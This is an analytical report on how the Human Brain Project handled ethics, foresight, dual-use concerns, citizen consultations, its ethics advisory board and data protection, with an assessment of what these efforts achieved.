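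The report on computing and robotics (2016) covered subjects further from the project. It described a future in which AI adds to human intelligence rather than replacing it, yet it listed the replacement of human workers by robots and computers among the main effects to expect within five to ten years. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the people whose abilities AI extends are different from those who lose their jobs. The report predicted that machines that respond to emotion would be used in the care of vulnerable people and in the sex industry. It also said that armies might use civilian brain research for weapons and other military systems. Energy use, electronic waste, and opaque algorithms in insurance and credit scoring were also on its list.

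The authors acknowledged that most of this did not arise specifically from the HBP, though several strands of its research could contribute. They recommended a project-wide review of how those strands might combine. An individual laboratory would have found less to act on in this report than in the other two.

### The workshop at Hermance

The Lab's best example of its own influence is a workshop held on 11–13 June 2015 at the Fondation Brocher, in the Swiss village of Hermance. The HBP's neuroscientists had become wary of outsiders after the revolt of 2014, but a doctoral student associated with the Lab was already doing fieldwork inside one of the main simulation laboratories. The scientists there invited the student and a Lab member to a closed meeting in London, where modellers and experimenters were discussing a small region of the hippocampus. The meeting convinced them both that the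 HBP badly needed better relations with other modellers. The Lab already had a workshop coming up and offered to organise it jointly with the neuroscientists.

HBP researchers named the outside modellers they most wanted to reach, and the Lab invited them from Europe and the United States. Many of these modellers distrusted the project. One participant described the fear as "one model to rule them all". The programme left plenty of time for small groups and for debate over beer.

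Much of the discussion was practical. Brain models often can't be combined because they run on different software. NeuroML, a shared language for describing neurons, had solved only part of the problem, since two modellers may still describe the same neuron in different detail and with different variables. One working group proposed sessions where researchers would try to make their data work with a single HBP tool and, if it failed, add the missing check to the software on the spot. Another group, on clinical uses, advised the HBP to serve existing research groups rather than lead them.

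Eight years later, the Lab's members wrote in Bitsch's anthology that the workshop's main long-term effect was unexpected. It led to a conversation with the team behind The Virtual Brain, a platform for simulating whole-brain activity, which then joined the HBP and became a key part of it. If they are right, this affected the project's science more than anything the Uppsala group described.

The claim rests on the Lab's own account, though, and by 2015 the HBP had been ordered to open itself to other kinds of modelling, so The Virtual Brain might have joined without the workshop. It is also an odd success for a foresight group, because nobody at Hermance had to predict anything. The social scientists helped by being on good terms with people who did not get along with each other.

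### From "dual use" to four kinds of use

EU rules required the HBP to work only on civil applications, but a project can easily comply with that rule and still produce something that an army or a secret service wants. The Danish Board and the Lab began discussing this with outside experts in January 2015, in a webinar whose topics ranged from infectious disease to autonomous weapons, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *Publications, Webinars and other Resources, Human Brain Project*.

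The Lab's research led it to reject the usual division between civilian and military use. Civilian and military bodies sometimes fund the same work, and armies use some research for civilian purposes. People also disagree about what counts as misuse. The Lab proposed looking instead for harmful uses in four areas: political, security, intelligence and military. This approach would cover a government that used brain research to manipulate its own citizens, which the civilian-military division would miss.

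To test the idea, the Lab held workshops with the scientists and engineers whose work seemed most likely to raise such problems. Together they wrote scenarios in the style of science fiction, including some about the security risks of supercomputers open to outside users. Many of the researchers were already worried.

SP12's Opinion on "responsible dual use" followed in 2018. It covers research with potential for harmful use in any of the four areas, and also research undertaken "without responsible regard to such potential uses". The second part makes carelessness a concern even where nobody intends harm.

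The HBP's directors then set up a Dual Use Working Group of neuroscientists, computer scientists, engineers and managers, which met every two months. Most members were also ethics rapporteurs, the researchers who reported on ethical issues in their own part of the project, so their regular reports came to cover misuse. The group trained students and young researchers, and another EU project asked it for advice.

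Inga Ulnicane, who describes all this in an essay in Bitsch's anthology, belonged to the ethics team. She quotes one outside judgement, from 2018, in which the ethicist Marcello Ienca and two colleagues called an HBP webinar "a first promising step" towards greater awareness. Her essay gives no example of research that the working group changed or stopped. That may be too much to expect, since much of the HBP's work was basic science, far from practical use.

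### Trust in AI

The Lab later turned to medical AI. In the Human Brain Project's *Machine Learning and Big Data for Neuro-Diagnostics*, it examined what would be needed before clinicians could use such tools to diagnose brain disorders. It found that much depended on personal trust between clinicians and model builders. Trust was stronger when the builders were open about their data and the logic of their algorithms, and when they made early use of clinicians' knowledge of their patients.

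In 2019 the four main groups in SP12 began a joint Opinion on AI, with help from the HBP's AI researchers. The Danish Board of Technology contributed a workshop of experts in Copenhagen that March and a round of citizen discussions. For these discussions, the Board also prepared a report for the European Commission, according to the Board's *EuropeSay*.

The Human Brain Project's 2021 *Opinion on Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* aimed to identify what the HBP could learn from the wider debate about AI and where it could contribute. It covers concerns such as premature use, commercial pressure, the transfer of technology to other countries, bias against particular groups and harm to democratic decision-making. The last three of its six recommendations to the HBP call for more research on selling the project's AI tools and on working with companies and foreign partners.

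The team carried out that research through interviews, a survey of the HBP's AI researchers and a workshop. But the workshop took place in November 2022, when the project had less than a year left, so any rules that came out of it would have to be for EBRAINS.

### Asking the citizens

The Danish Board held three large consultations besides the one on AI.

| Subject | Dates | Format | Participants |
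|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | February 2016 | Three-hour meetings | 123 people in Austria, Bulgaria, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Sweden |
| Dual use | September 2017 to March 2018 | Online survey and day-long workshops | 2,048 people online and 241 in workshops, in twelve countries |
| Disease signatures | Autumn 2021 to summer 2022 | Self-run online meetings and day-long workshops | More than 450 citizens and 25 experts in Denmark, England, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Spain |

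At the privacy meetings, people heard a presentation, filled in a questionnaire, interviewed one another in small groups and wrote recommendations. In the Danish Board of Technology's *EU citizens want to be informed of the use of their personal data* (2017), Bitsch reports that 76 per cent did not feel well enough informed about who had access to their data. The main worry for 52 per cent was that somebody would use the data for personal or financial gain instead of science. Fifty-eight per cent chose an answer that would let both public bodies and private companies use their data, subject to strict controls and an ethics review.

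The Board warned that it had recruited mainly around large cities, which limits what these percentages show. They are also averages of six national figures, so the eight people at the Swedish meeting count for as much as the 33 in Portugal. Without Sweden, the share who felt uninformed rises from 76 to about 86 per cent. The figure of 33 comes from *Citizens’ views on issues of privacy and data protection in medical research*, from FCT, the Portuguese research funding agency.

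The citizens asked the HBP to explain who used their data, how it obtained consent and where they could ask questions. They also wanted it to keep their data away from profit-making third parties. The Danish Board of Technology's *Citizen meeting* page says the national reports influenced the project's data policy, but does not name any rule that changed because of them.

The dual-use consultation was much bigger. The Danish Board of Technology's *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use of HBP* reports that people strongly supported brain research but feared surveillance, hacking and political manipulation. According to the Board's *Citizen workshops* page, workshop participants cared more about what the research was used for than about who used it. They regarded some military and intelligence use as inevitable and potentially beneficial. This fits the Lab's case against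 a simple civilian-military division but does not independently support it, because the organisers had framed the discussion around the Lab's four areas.

These citizens most wanted international law, ethical guidelines and a body to monitor and enforce them. Their views contributed to the 2018 Opinion. The working group that followed was a place for discussion and training and had no enforcement role. No single research project could have created the international enforcement body the citizens wanted.

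The Board changed its approach for the final round because it had come to believe that projects would make more use of citizens' advice if citizens and experts worked on it together. It chose disease signatures as the topic jointly with HBP researchers, and it designed two kinds of meeting.

In GlobalSay, a volunteer host invited friends, relatives or colleagues to talk for about two hours, at home or anywhere else with an internet connection. The Danish Board of Technology's *Become a Dialogue Host* explains that the host had no special role once the meeting began. A website replaced the moderator. It showed short videos and displayed questions for the group after each round. The format is cheap and easy to repeat in other countries. But people who volunteer to spend an evening on brain data are unlikely to be typical, and friends may already agree with each other.

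Mixing of Minds was a professionally moderated workshop lasting a full day. Citizens spent the morning on their own, so that they could form a view before any expert influenced it, and the experts joined them afterwards to develop the ideas further. The two formats together produced five recommendations:

- an independent European board to oversee the collection and sharing of data;
- clear reports to the public, in plain language, on what brain research finds;
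- more research on prevention and on the social causes of poor brain health;
- a wider spread of funding, including for non-profit research and neglected diseases;
- consent forms that ordinary people can understand.

The organisers promised in the Danish Board of Technology's *Engage with citizens about the future of neuroscience* to present the results to the managers of the HBP and EBRAINS and to European decision-makers. There is little sign of what the managers did with them. In Bitsch's anthology, published six months before the project ended, the Board's staff suggest ways to build the advice into EBRAINS. Damian Eke, who worked on the HBP's data rules, still lists citizens' views among the things he hopes to add. EBRAINS later set up an ethics committee, which is the closest thing to the board the citizens asked for, but the HBP's own task force came up with the plan for it.

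### Too early and too late

The Lab's members openly said they found it hard to change the research itself. They found that scientists used the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, the lack of early knowledge, to avoid responsibility. The scientists argued that because nobody can foresee the consequences of basic research, nobody can expect them to plan for those consequences, and regulators should deal with any harm when it appears. Even researchers who worried about autonomous weapons seldom thought the worry was relevant to their daily work.

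They had a point, since someone who models a single type of neuron has no control over what a company builds years later. But the HBP had also promised to help European industry, and its scientists could hardly count on useful applications while treating harmful ones as unknowable. The Lab responded by showing them how earlier technologies had moved from the laboratory into use. It also found that many researchers had thought about misuse without prompting, and that bench scientists were sometimes the first to see a possible application.

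The Lab also faced the other half of the dilemma, because the direction of the HBP's older research programmes was largely fixed by the time the social scientists arrived. This made the research hard to redirect, even though it was still too early to know what it would lead to. The Lab thought it was normal for social scientists to arrive this late, because most research is well under way before it wins a grant that comes with duties of this kind.

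Looking back in 2023, the Lab's members claimed to have raised awareness among "some" HBP researchers and called for ways to give foresight real influence over a project's priorities. They concluded that foresight researchers need to be involved early and to have "accepted and valued roles with the governing bodies". They had an obvious interest in saying so, but their record gives the argument some support, since it was the HBP's directors who had decided to create the Dual Use Working Group, the Lab's main example of a lasting change.

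## How were ethical concerns raised and handled, and did it work?

Most ethical questions in the HBP were more ordinary than the military use of brain research, such as whether a laboratory could study patients or animals. The ethics committee of the laboratory's own university or hospital decided this under national law. The scientist described the study and its risks in advance, and the committee approved it, refused it or asked for changes. The HBP could not replace this step, but it added other people to check that every laboratory had its approvals and to deal with questions for which local committees had no rules.

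| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| Local ethics committees | Approved or refused individual studies |
| Ethics rapporteurs | Reported the issues in their own subproject and kept their colleagues informed |
| Ethics management team | Wrote procedures, collected proof of approvals and supported the rapporteurs |
| Ethics Advisory Board (EAB) | Advised the directors, on request or on its own initiative |
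| Ombudsperson | Dealt with complaints about research integrity |
| Directors and the Science and Infrastructure Board | Decided whether to adopt recommendations |

### The route of one concern

The HBP's Neurorobotics Platform was software for connecting brain models to simulated robots. Its makers released it under the GNU General Public License, an open-source licence that does not allow them to forbid military use. So an army could use the platform, although EU rules limited the HBP itself to civil applications.

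The platform's ethics rapporteur was Francesca Cavallaro of the Technical University of Munich. *Overview of ethical issues across the HBP* (Guerrero, 2023) describes how rapporteurs worked. They discussed possible problems with colleagues in their own work package and met the other rapporteurs, and each had a partner on the EAB to consult. They presented the issues to the EAB and Bernd Stahl, the Ethics Director, at a "trilateral" meeting. Each work package then summarised its issues on a single page, which it updated every year.

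The robotics team's entry for 2023 lists a disclaimer on the platform's website and in its documentation. The team also suggested a risk-benefit analysis and a policy on the conflict between open science and preventing misuse. A disclaimer won't prevent military use, and the developers could not resolve the conflict themselves because the HBP had committed to both aims. They needed a decision from higher up, but Guerrero doesn't report one.

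Complaints about research integrity went through the ombudsperson instead. In the HBP's last phase, the governance staff took over this role, wrote out its procedures in full and had the directors approve them. They received complaints at a dedicated email address. Because they reported to the managers of their work package, they had to get those managers to agree that complaints would stay confidential. A separate reporting line would have been safer, since a manager might be the subject of a complaint.

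### What the rapporteurs found

The rapporteur role grew out of early research by the ethics management team. *Beyond Research Ethics* (Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team interviewed the leaders of all the subprojects and then surveyed everyone in the HBP. The answers showed that people in different disciplines understood ethics differently, and that an occasional questionnaire would not be enough. At the EAB's suggestion, the team found a rapporteur in each subproject who knew the science and could talk to colleagues about it.

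The issues in the 2023 overview are mostly practical. Brain modellers worried about "drift", in which others unknowingly use a model for something it was not designed for. The consciousness researchers feared that fully anonymising patient data would make it useless. They considered replacing true values with ranges around them to make patients harder to identify.

The computing team listed energy use and the abuse of supercomputers as ethical concerns. It was also concerned about SpiNNaker, the Manchester computer modelled on networks of neurons. The team had sold or lent SpiNNaker circuit boards only under a strict academic licence. But Manchester had developed the hardware outside the HBP, under a contract with no such restriction, so nothing obliged it to keep the licence in future.

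### The Ethics Advisory Board

SP12's steering committee set up two outside committees at the start of the project, and their members started in 2014. One committee, with nine members, took a strategic view of ethical, legal and social questions. The other, with six, was supposed to help laboratories meet ethical standards and comply with European, national and regional law. According to Linnaeus University, Kevin Grimes, a clinical and forensic psychologist at the Karolinska Institute, organised a selection committee to find the members. Peter Gierow managed the secretariat at Linnaeus.

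In Bitsch's anthology, three early members, Berit Bringedal, Markus Christen and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, look back on their work. Their instructions were vague, so they spent the first period working out their role. They soon decided that the research ethics committee was legally superfluous, because local committees already did its job. They also found that the HBP's newer problems could not be neatly divided between the two committees. For example, when institutions in several countries share large datasets under conflicting laws, the problem is partly one of research ethics and partly one of law and organisation.

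In 2015 the HBP therefore merged the committees into the Ethics Advisory Board (EAB), with nine members instead of fifteen. Experts on robotics and information systems joined as the project developed, and the HBP replaced many of the board's members in 2020. The Peace Research Institute Oslo has also announced that its research professor Kristin Sandvik was appointed to the board.

The new board found that the familiar questions of neuroethics mattered less than how the project was organised. Christen, Biller-Andorno and colleagues (2016) explain in *Ethical Challenges of Simulation-Driven Big Neuroscience* that neuroscientists traditionally work in small groups, whereas the HBP brought together many researchers from different disciplines who answered to one large public funder. The board wanted clear lines of responsibility, routine declarations of interest and a record of where all data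 came from. Bringedal, Christen and colleagues (2017), in *"Strangers" in Neuroscientific Research*, base such measures on three principles: do no harm, weigh benefits against harms, and be transparent.

Bringedal and colleagues aptly call the advisers "external insiders". They came from outside the HBP, took no pay and could raise an issue without waiting for a request. SP12 supplied the board's secretariat but did not direct its advice. These arrangements made the board reasonably independent of the neuroscientists and the directors. It was less independent of SP12. The two met about once a year to agree on shared concerns, and they wrote an Opinion together, which the board could hardly judge from outside. When the governance staff took over the secretariat in 2020, the board became more independent of the ethicists but less independent of the project's managers.

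### Ethics management at De Montfort

Stahl's team at De Montfort University had to show the European Commission that every laboratory was following the rules. William Knight, who ran the compliance work, admits in the anthology that the early attempts got unsatisfactory reviews because the team's records did not cover all of the research. The team then began collecting details of every task in the project, more than 100 in the last phase.

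The ethics team sent each task leader an online questionnaire based on the European Commission's own self-assessment form. It then checked the documents and asked for explanations until both sides agreed on what the research involved and which rules applied. Outside experts hired by the Commission examined the results, sometimes two or three times a year. The team's clearest veto came in the last phase and applied only to groups that wanted to join the HBP as partners. These groups also had to complete an ethics form, and the Science and Infrastructure Board could not select them until the team had cleared it.

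Early on, SP12 considered listing every ethical issue it expected and preparing a position on each. Members called this the "laundry list" and debated it at length. The opponents won, arguing that the possible issues were endless and the team would spread its effort too thinly. But the Commission's reviewers kept asking what the issues were, so Stahl and his colleagues drew an "ethics map". It arranged issues by how far formal rules already covered them and by whether they concerned the process or the outcomes of research.

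Seven or eight years later, Stahl found that every category on the map still applied. Animal research had become less important, and AI was the main addition. He now leans towards the laundry list, as long as a project starts from issues that earlier researchers have identified. This seems right for a project like the HBP, since most of its problems were already familiar from medicine or computing. AI is an exception, but the Foresight Lab had published a report on it in 2016, so SP12 may have had less need for better predictions than for better use of its own groups' work.

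### Ethics as a conversation

Stahl and colleagues also offer a theory to support these methods, arguing that a single ethics review before a study begins has several faults. Committee members can judge only what they know about, which may not be much in a new field. Committees in different places reach different decisions, so researchers can look for a lenient one. Members concentrate on protecting participants and usually assume that the research is worth doing. Once a study is approved, the scientist may think that the ethical work is finished.

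Their alternative draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Immanuel Kant had asked each person to act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Habermas turned this individual test into a collective one, in which a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion. For the HBP, this meant treating the compliance questionnaire as the start of a conversation and regularly bringing together the rapporteurs, the EAB and the Commission's reviewers.

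Habermas gives a good reason for talking more, but the HBP's meetings did not meet his standard. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were not equals. A junior researcher can't speak as freely as a professor or a Commission official. Many of the people affected were also absent. The patients whose records the HBP wanted to use took no part in the trilateral meetings, and SP12 consulted citizens separately. Stahl and colleagues also warn that opening up the discussion could help well-organised groups with a religious or political agenda to obstruct research.

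### Data protection, from report to rules

SP12's influence is easiest to follow in data protection. After the Foresight Lab's 2015 report on medicine, SP12 and the EAB wrote their joint Opinion and presented it to the directors. The Science and Infrastructure Board then approved a Data Governance Working Group, which the ethics management team coordinated. The group proposed a project-wide data policy manual and a data protection officer, and the HBP's management accepted both. By April 2017 the HBP was advertising the officer's post internally. The Danish Board of Technology meanwhile held webinars on informed consent and self-tracking devices.

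Some of this would probably have happened anyway. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and from May 2018 many organisations that handled health data on a large scale had to appoint a data protection officer. The Opinion helped the HBP start early, with a group that could turn the law into instructions for scientists.

The Medical Informatics Platform was designed to protect patient data. Each hospital kept "pseudonymised" records, in which codes replace names, on a server that only its own clinicians and researchers could use. A second server held anonymised records, with no code leading back to the patient, for use across hospitals. Researchers using it saw only combined results and could not retrieve individual records. Stahl and colleagues count the platform's attention to privacy among the effects of their ethics dialogues, but don't say who proposed it.

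According to Damian Eke, people still interpreted the GDPR differently in 2023, and the rules did not yet deal with bias or a lack of diversity in the data. More worryingly, the three board members say the EAB never had an overall view of what personal data HBP teams were collecting or where it went.

### Trust and audit

SP12's two main jobs were hard to combine. The Foresight Lab wanted scientists to talk openly about their doubts, while the ethics managers had to check the same scientists' paperwork. The Lab's members said SP12 was not an "ethics police force" and that ethics management was essentially an audit. They wanted to keep the two jobs separate so they could meet scientists informally and as equals while the De Montfort team handled the formal checks.

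Knight takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that scientists who wonder about the ethics of their work often go first to the compliance officer, because they at least know there are rules. An officer who knows enough about ethics can then ask what else the work might involve, challenge the scientist's assumptions and suggest an expert.

Both approaches have advantages. The Lab's contacts got its members invited to a closed scientific meeting, which an auditor might not have managed. But informal contact reaches only people willing to talk, while the questionnaire went to every task leader. Under Knight's approach, scientists may keep a worry to themselves if the person listening also prepares the files for the Commission. The rapporteurs had the same problem because they took part in the Commission's ethics reviews.

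In 2017 the Lab's members wrote that SP12 had so far kept ethics management from becoming its main task. But later HBP slides from ERCIM, a European consortium of computing institutes, list "compliance issues tend to dominate the RRI agenda" among the lessons of 2013 to 2020. Stahl and two colleagues have since argued in *From Ethics to Compliance and Back* for making philosophical reflection part of the core scientific work again.

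### Whose job was it?

The Lab's members also had to keep telling people, inside and outside the HBP, that scientists could not leave ethics to the ethicists. The rapporteurs helped with this, because most of them worked in the scientific and technical teams. SP12 also trained researchers to recognise ethical problems for themselves.

The arrangements for handling ethical concerns had only partly worked by 2023. Guerrero lists seventeen rapporteurs, but they included Tonii Leach of De Montfort, who represented Work Package 3, and the philosopher Michele Farisco, who was one of those for Work Package 2. Researchers in Work Package 3, which covered brain-inspired AI and robotics, thought many of their tasks were too fundamental to raise clear ethical problems, and some did not know that the HBP offered any help. The RRI team still complained that people tended to add ethical issues "as an afterthought".

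Several teams also passed responsibility to others. According to the medical platform's entry, hospitals and research centres are solely responsible for the ethics of the data they supply, and users are responsible for any misuse. The modellers say that users must apply a model properly once it is released, though they accept that its limits should be clear. Each position is defensible, but together they leave the people who build the tools responsible for rather little.

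The project's leaders did not always set a good example in declaring their interests. Members of the governing bodies had to do so about once a year, but many treated it as form-filling and responded only after several reminders. In 2022 the governance staff, working with the EAB, introduced a new policy and form, and the chairs of the governing bodies began reviewing the answers. Three members of one board still did not provide the required information after repeated requests.

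### Did it work?

The best outside evidence in the ethics team's favour is the Commission's second-to-last review, in May 2022. Knight reports that it gave the HBP the highest rating for ethics, "excellent", for the first time. The rating was a real improvement on the early reviews, but it came more than eight years into a ten-year project. It is good evidence that the HBP had learned to document and manage its ethical obligations, but weaker evidence that the science had changed.

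Stahl and colleagues say the wider effect is hard to measure because nobody can know how the HBP would have developed under another system. That is true, but the team could still have counted the concerns people raised through each route and recorded what happened to them. Those records would have shown whether the robotics software case was typical.

The three board members claim some success, having helped to create a system for registering concerns, the post of ombudsperson and the network of rapporteurs. But they also say that a few volunteers could not keep up with every sensitive issue in such a large project, so the board had to limit itself to the higher-level issues that coordinators and team leaders submitted. That is a serious weakness in an oversight body, because the people it oversees choose which issues it reviews.

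Former members of the EAB found no effective remedy for "optimism bias", the tendency to expect too much of one's own project, or for the danger that a project becomes "too big to fail", which gives people a reason not to look into its problems. The 2014 revolt illustrates the difficulty, because the HBP revised its promises only after a public protest. The EAB did not yet exist, but nothing its former members describe suggests that it could have brought about that revision.

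They suggest that future projects should define an ethics board's task before appointing anyone, and consider paying the members. They also advise modesty, because a project that oversells its science to win funding may oversell its ethics too. They think this probably happened with both SP12 and their own committees. They also think an ethics committee that takes on all the social effects of new technology may do more harm than good.

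In an essay that grew out of an HBP conference, the RRI theorist René von Schomberg says he thinks SP12's approach made the research more responsible but left responsible innovation largely unaddressed. Doctors have used electroconvulsive therapy since 1938 without understanding well how it works. He fears that companies will use the HBP's open data to develop many more poorly understood devices, with private algorithms that neither regulators nor other researchers can inspect. The HBP's innovation office seemed to him to encourage anything with commercial potential.

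Guerrero's overview partly supports him. The innovation team collected research groups' plans for bringing their results to market but did not assess the ethics of those plans. It said a specialist committee should look for the dangers. However, it did require groups to go through an ethics checklist when they rated a technology's readiness, and it promised to tell the ethics committee about risks in working with companies.

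As a remedy, von Schomberg proposes a code of conduct for companies that use HBP data, possibly as part of the licence. This could work for data whose owners can still set conditions, but not for the robotics software, because its developers had already given up the right to restrict its use.
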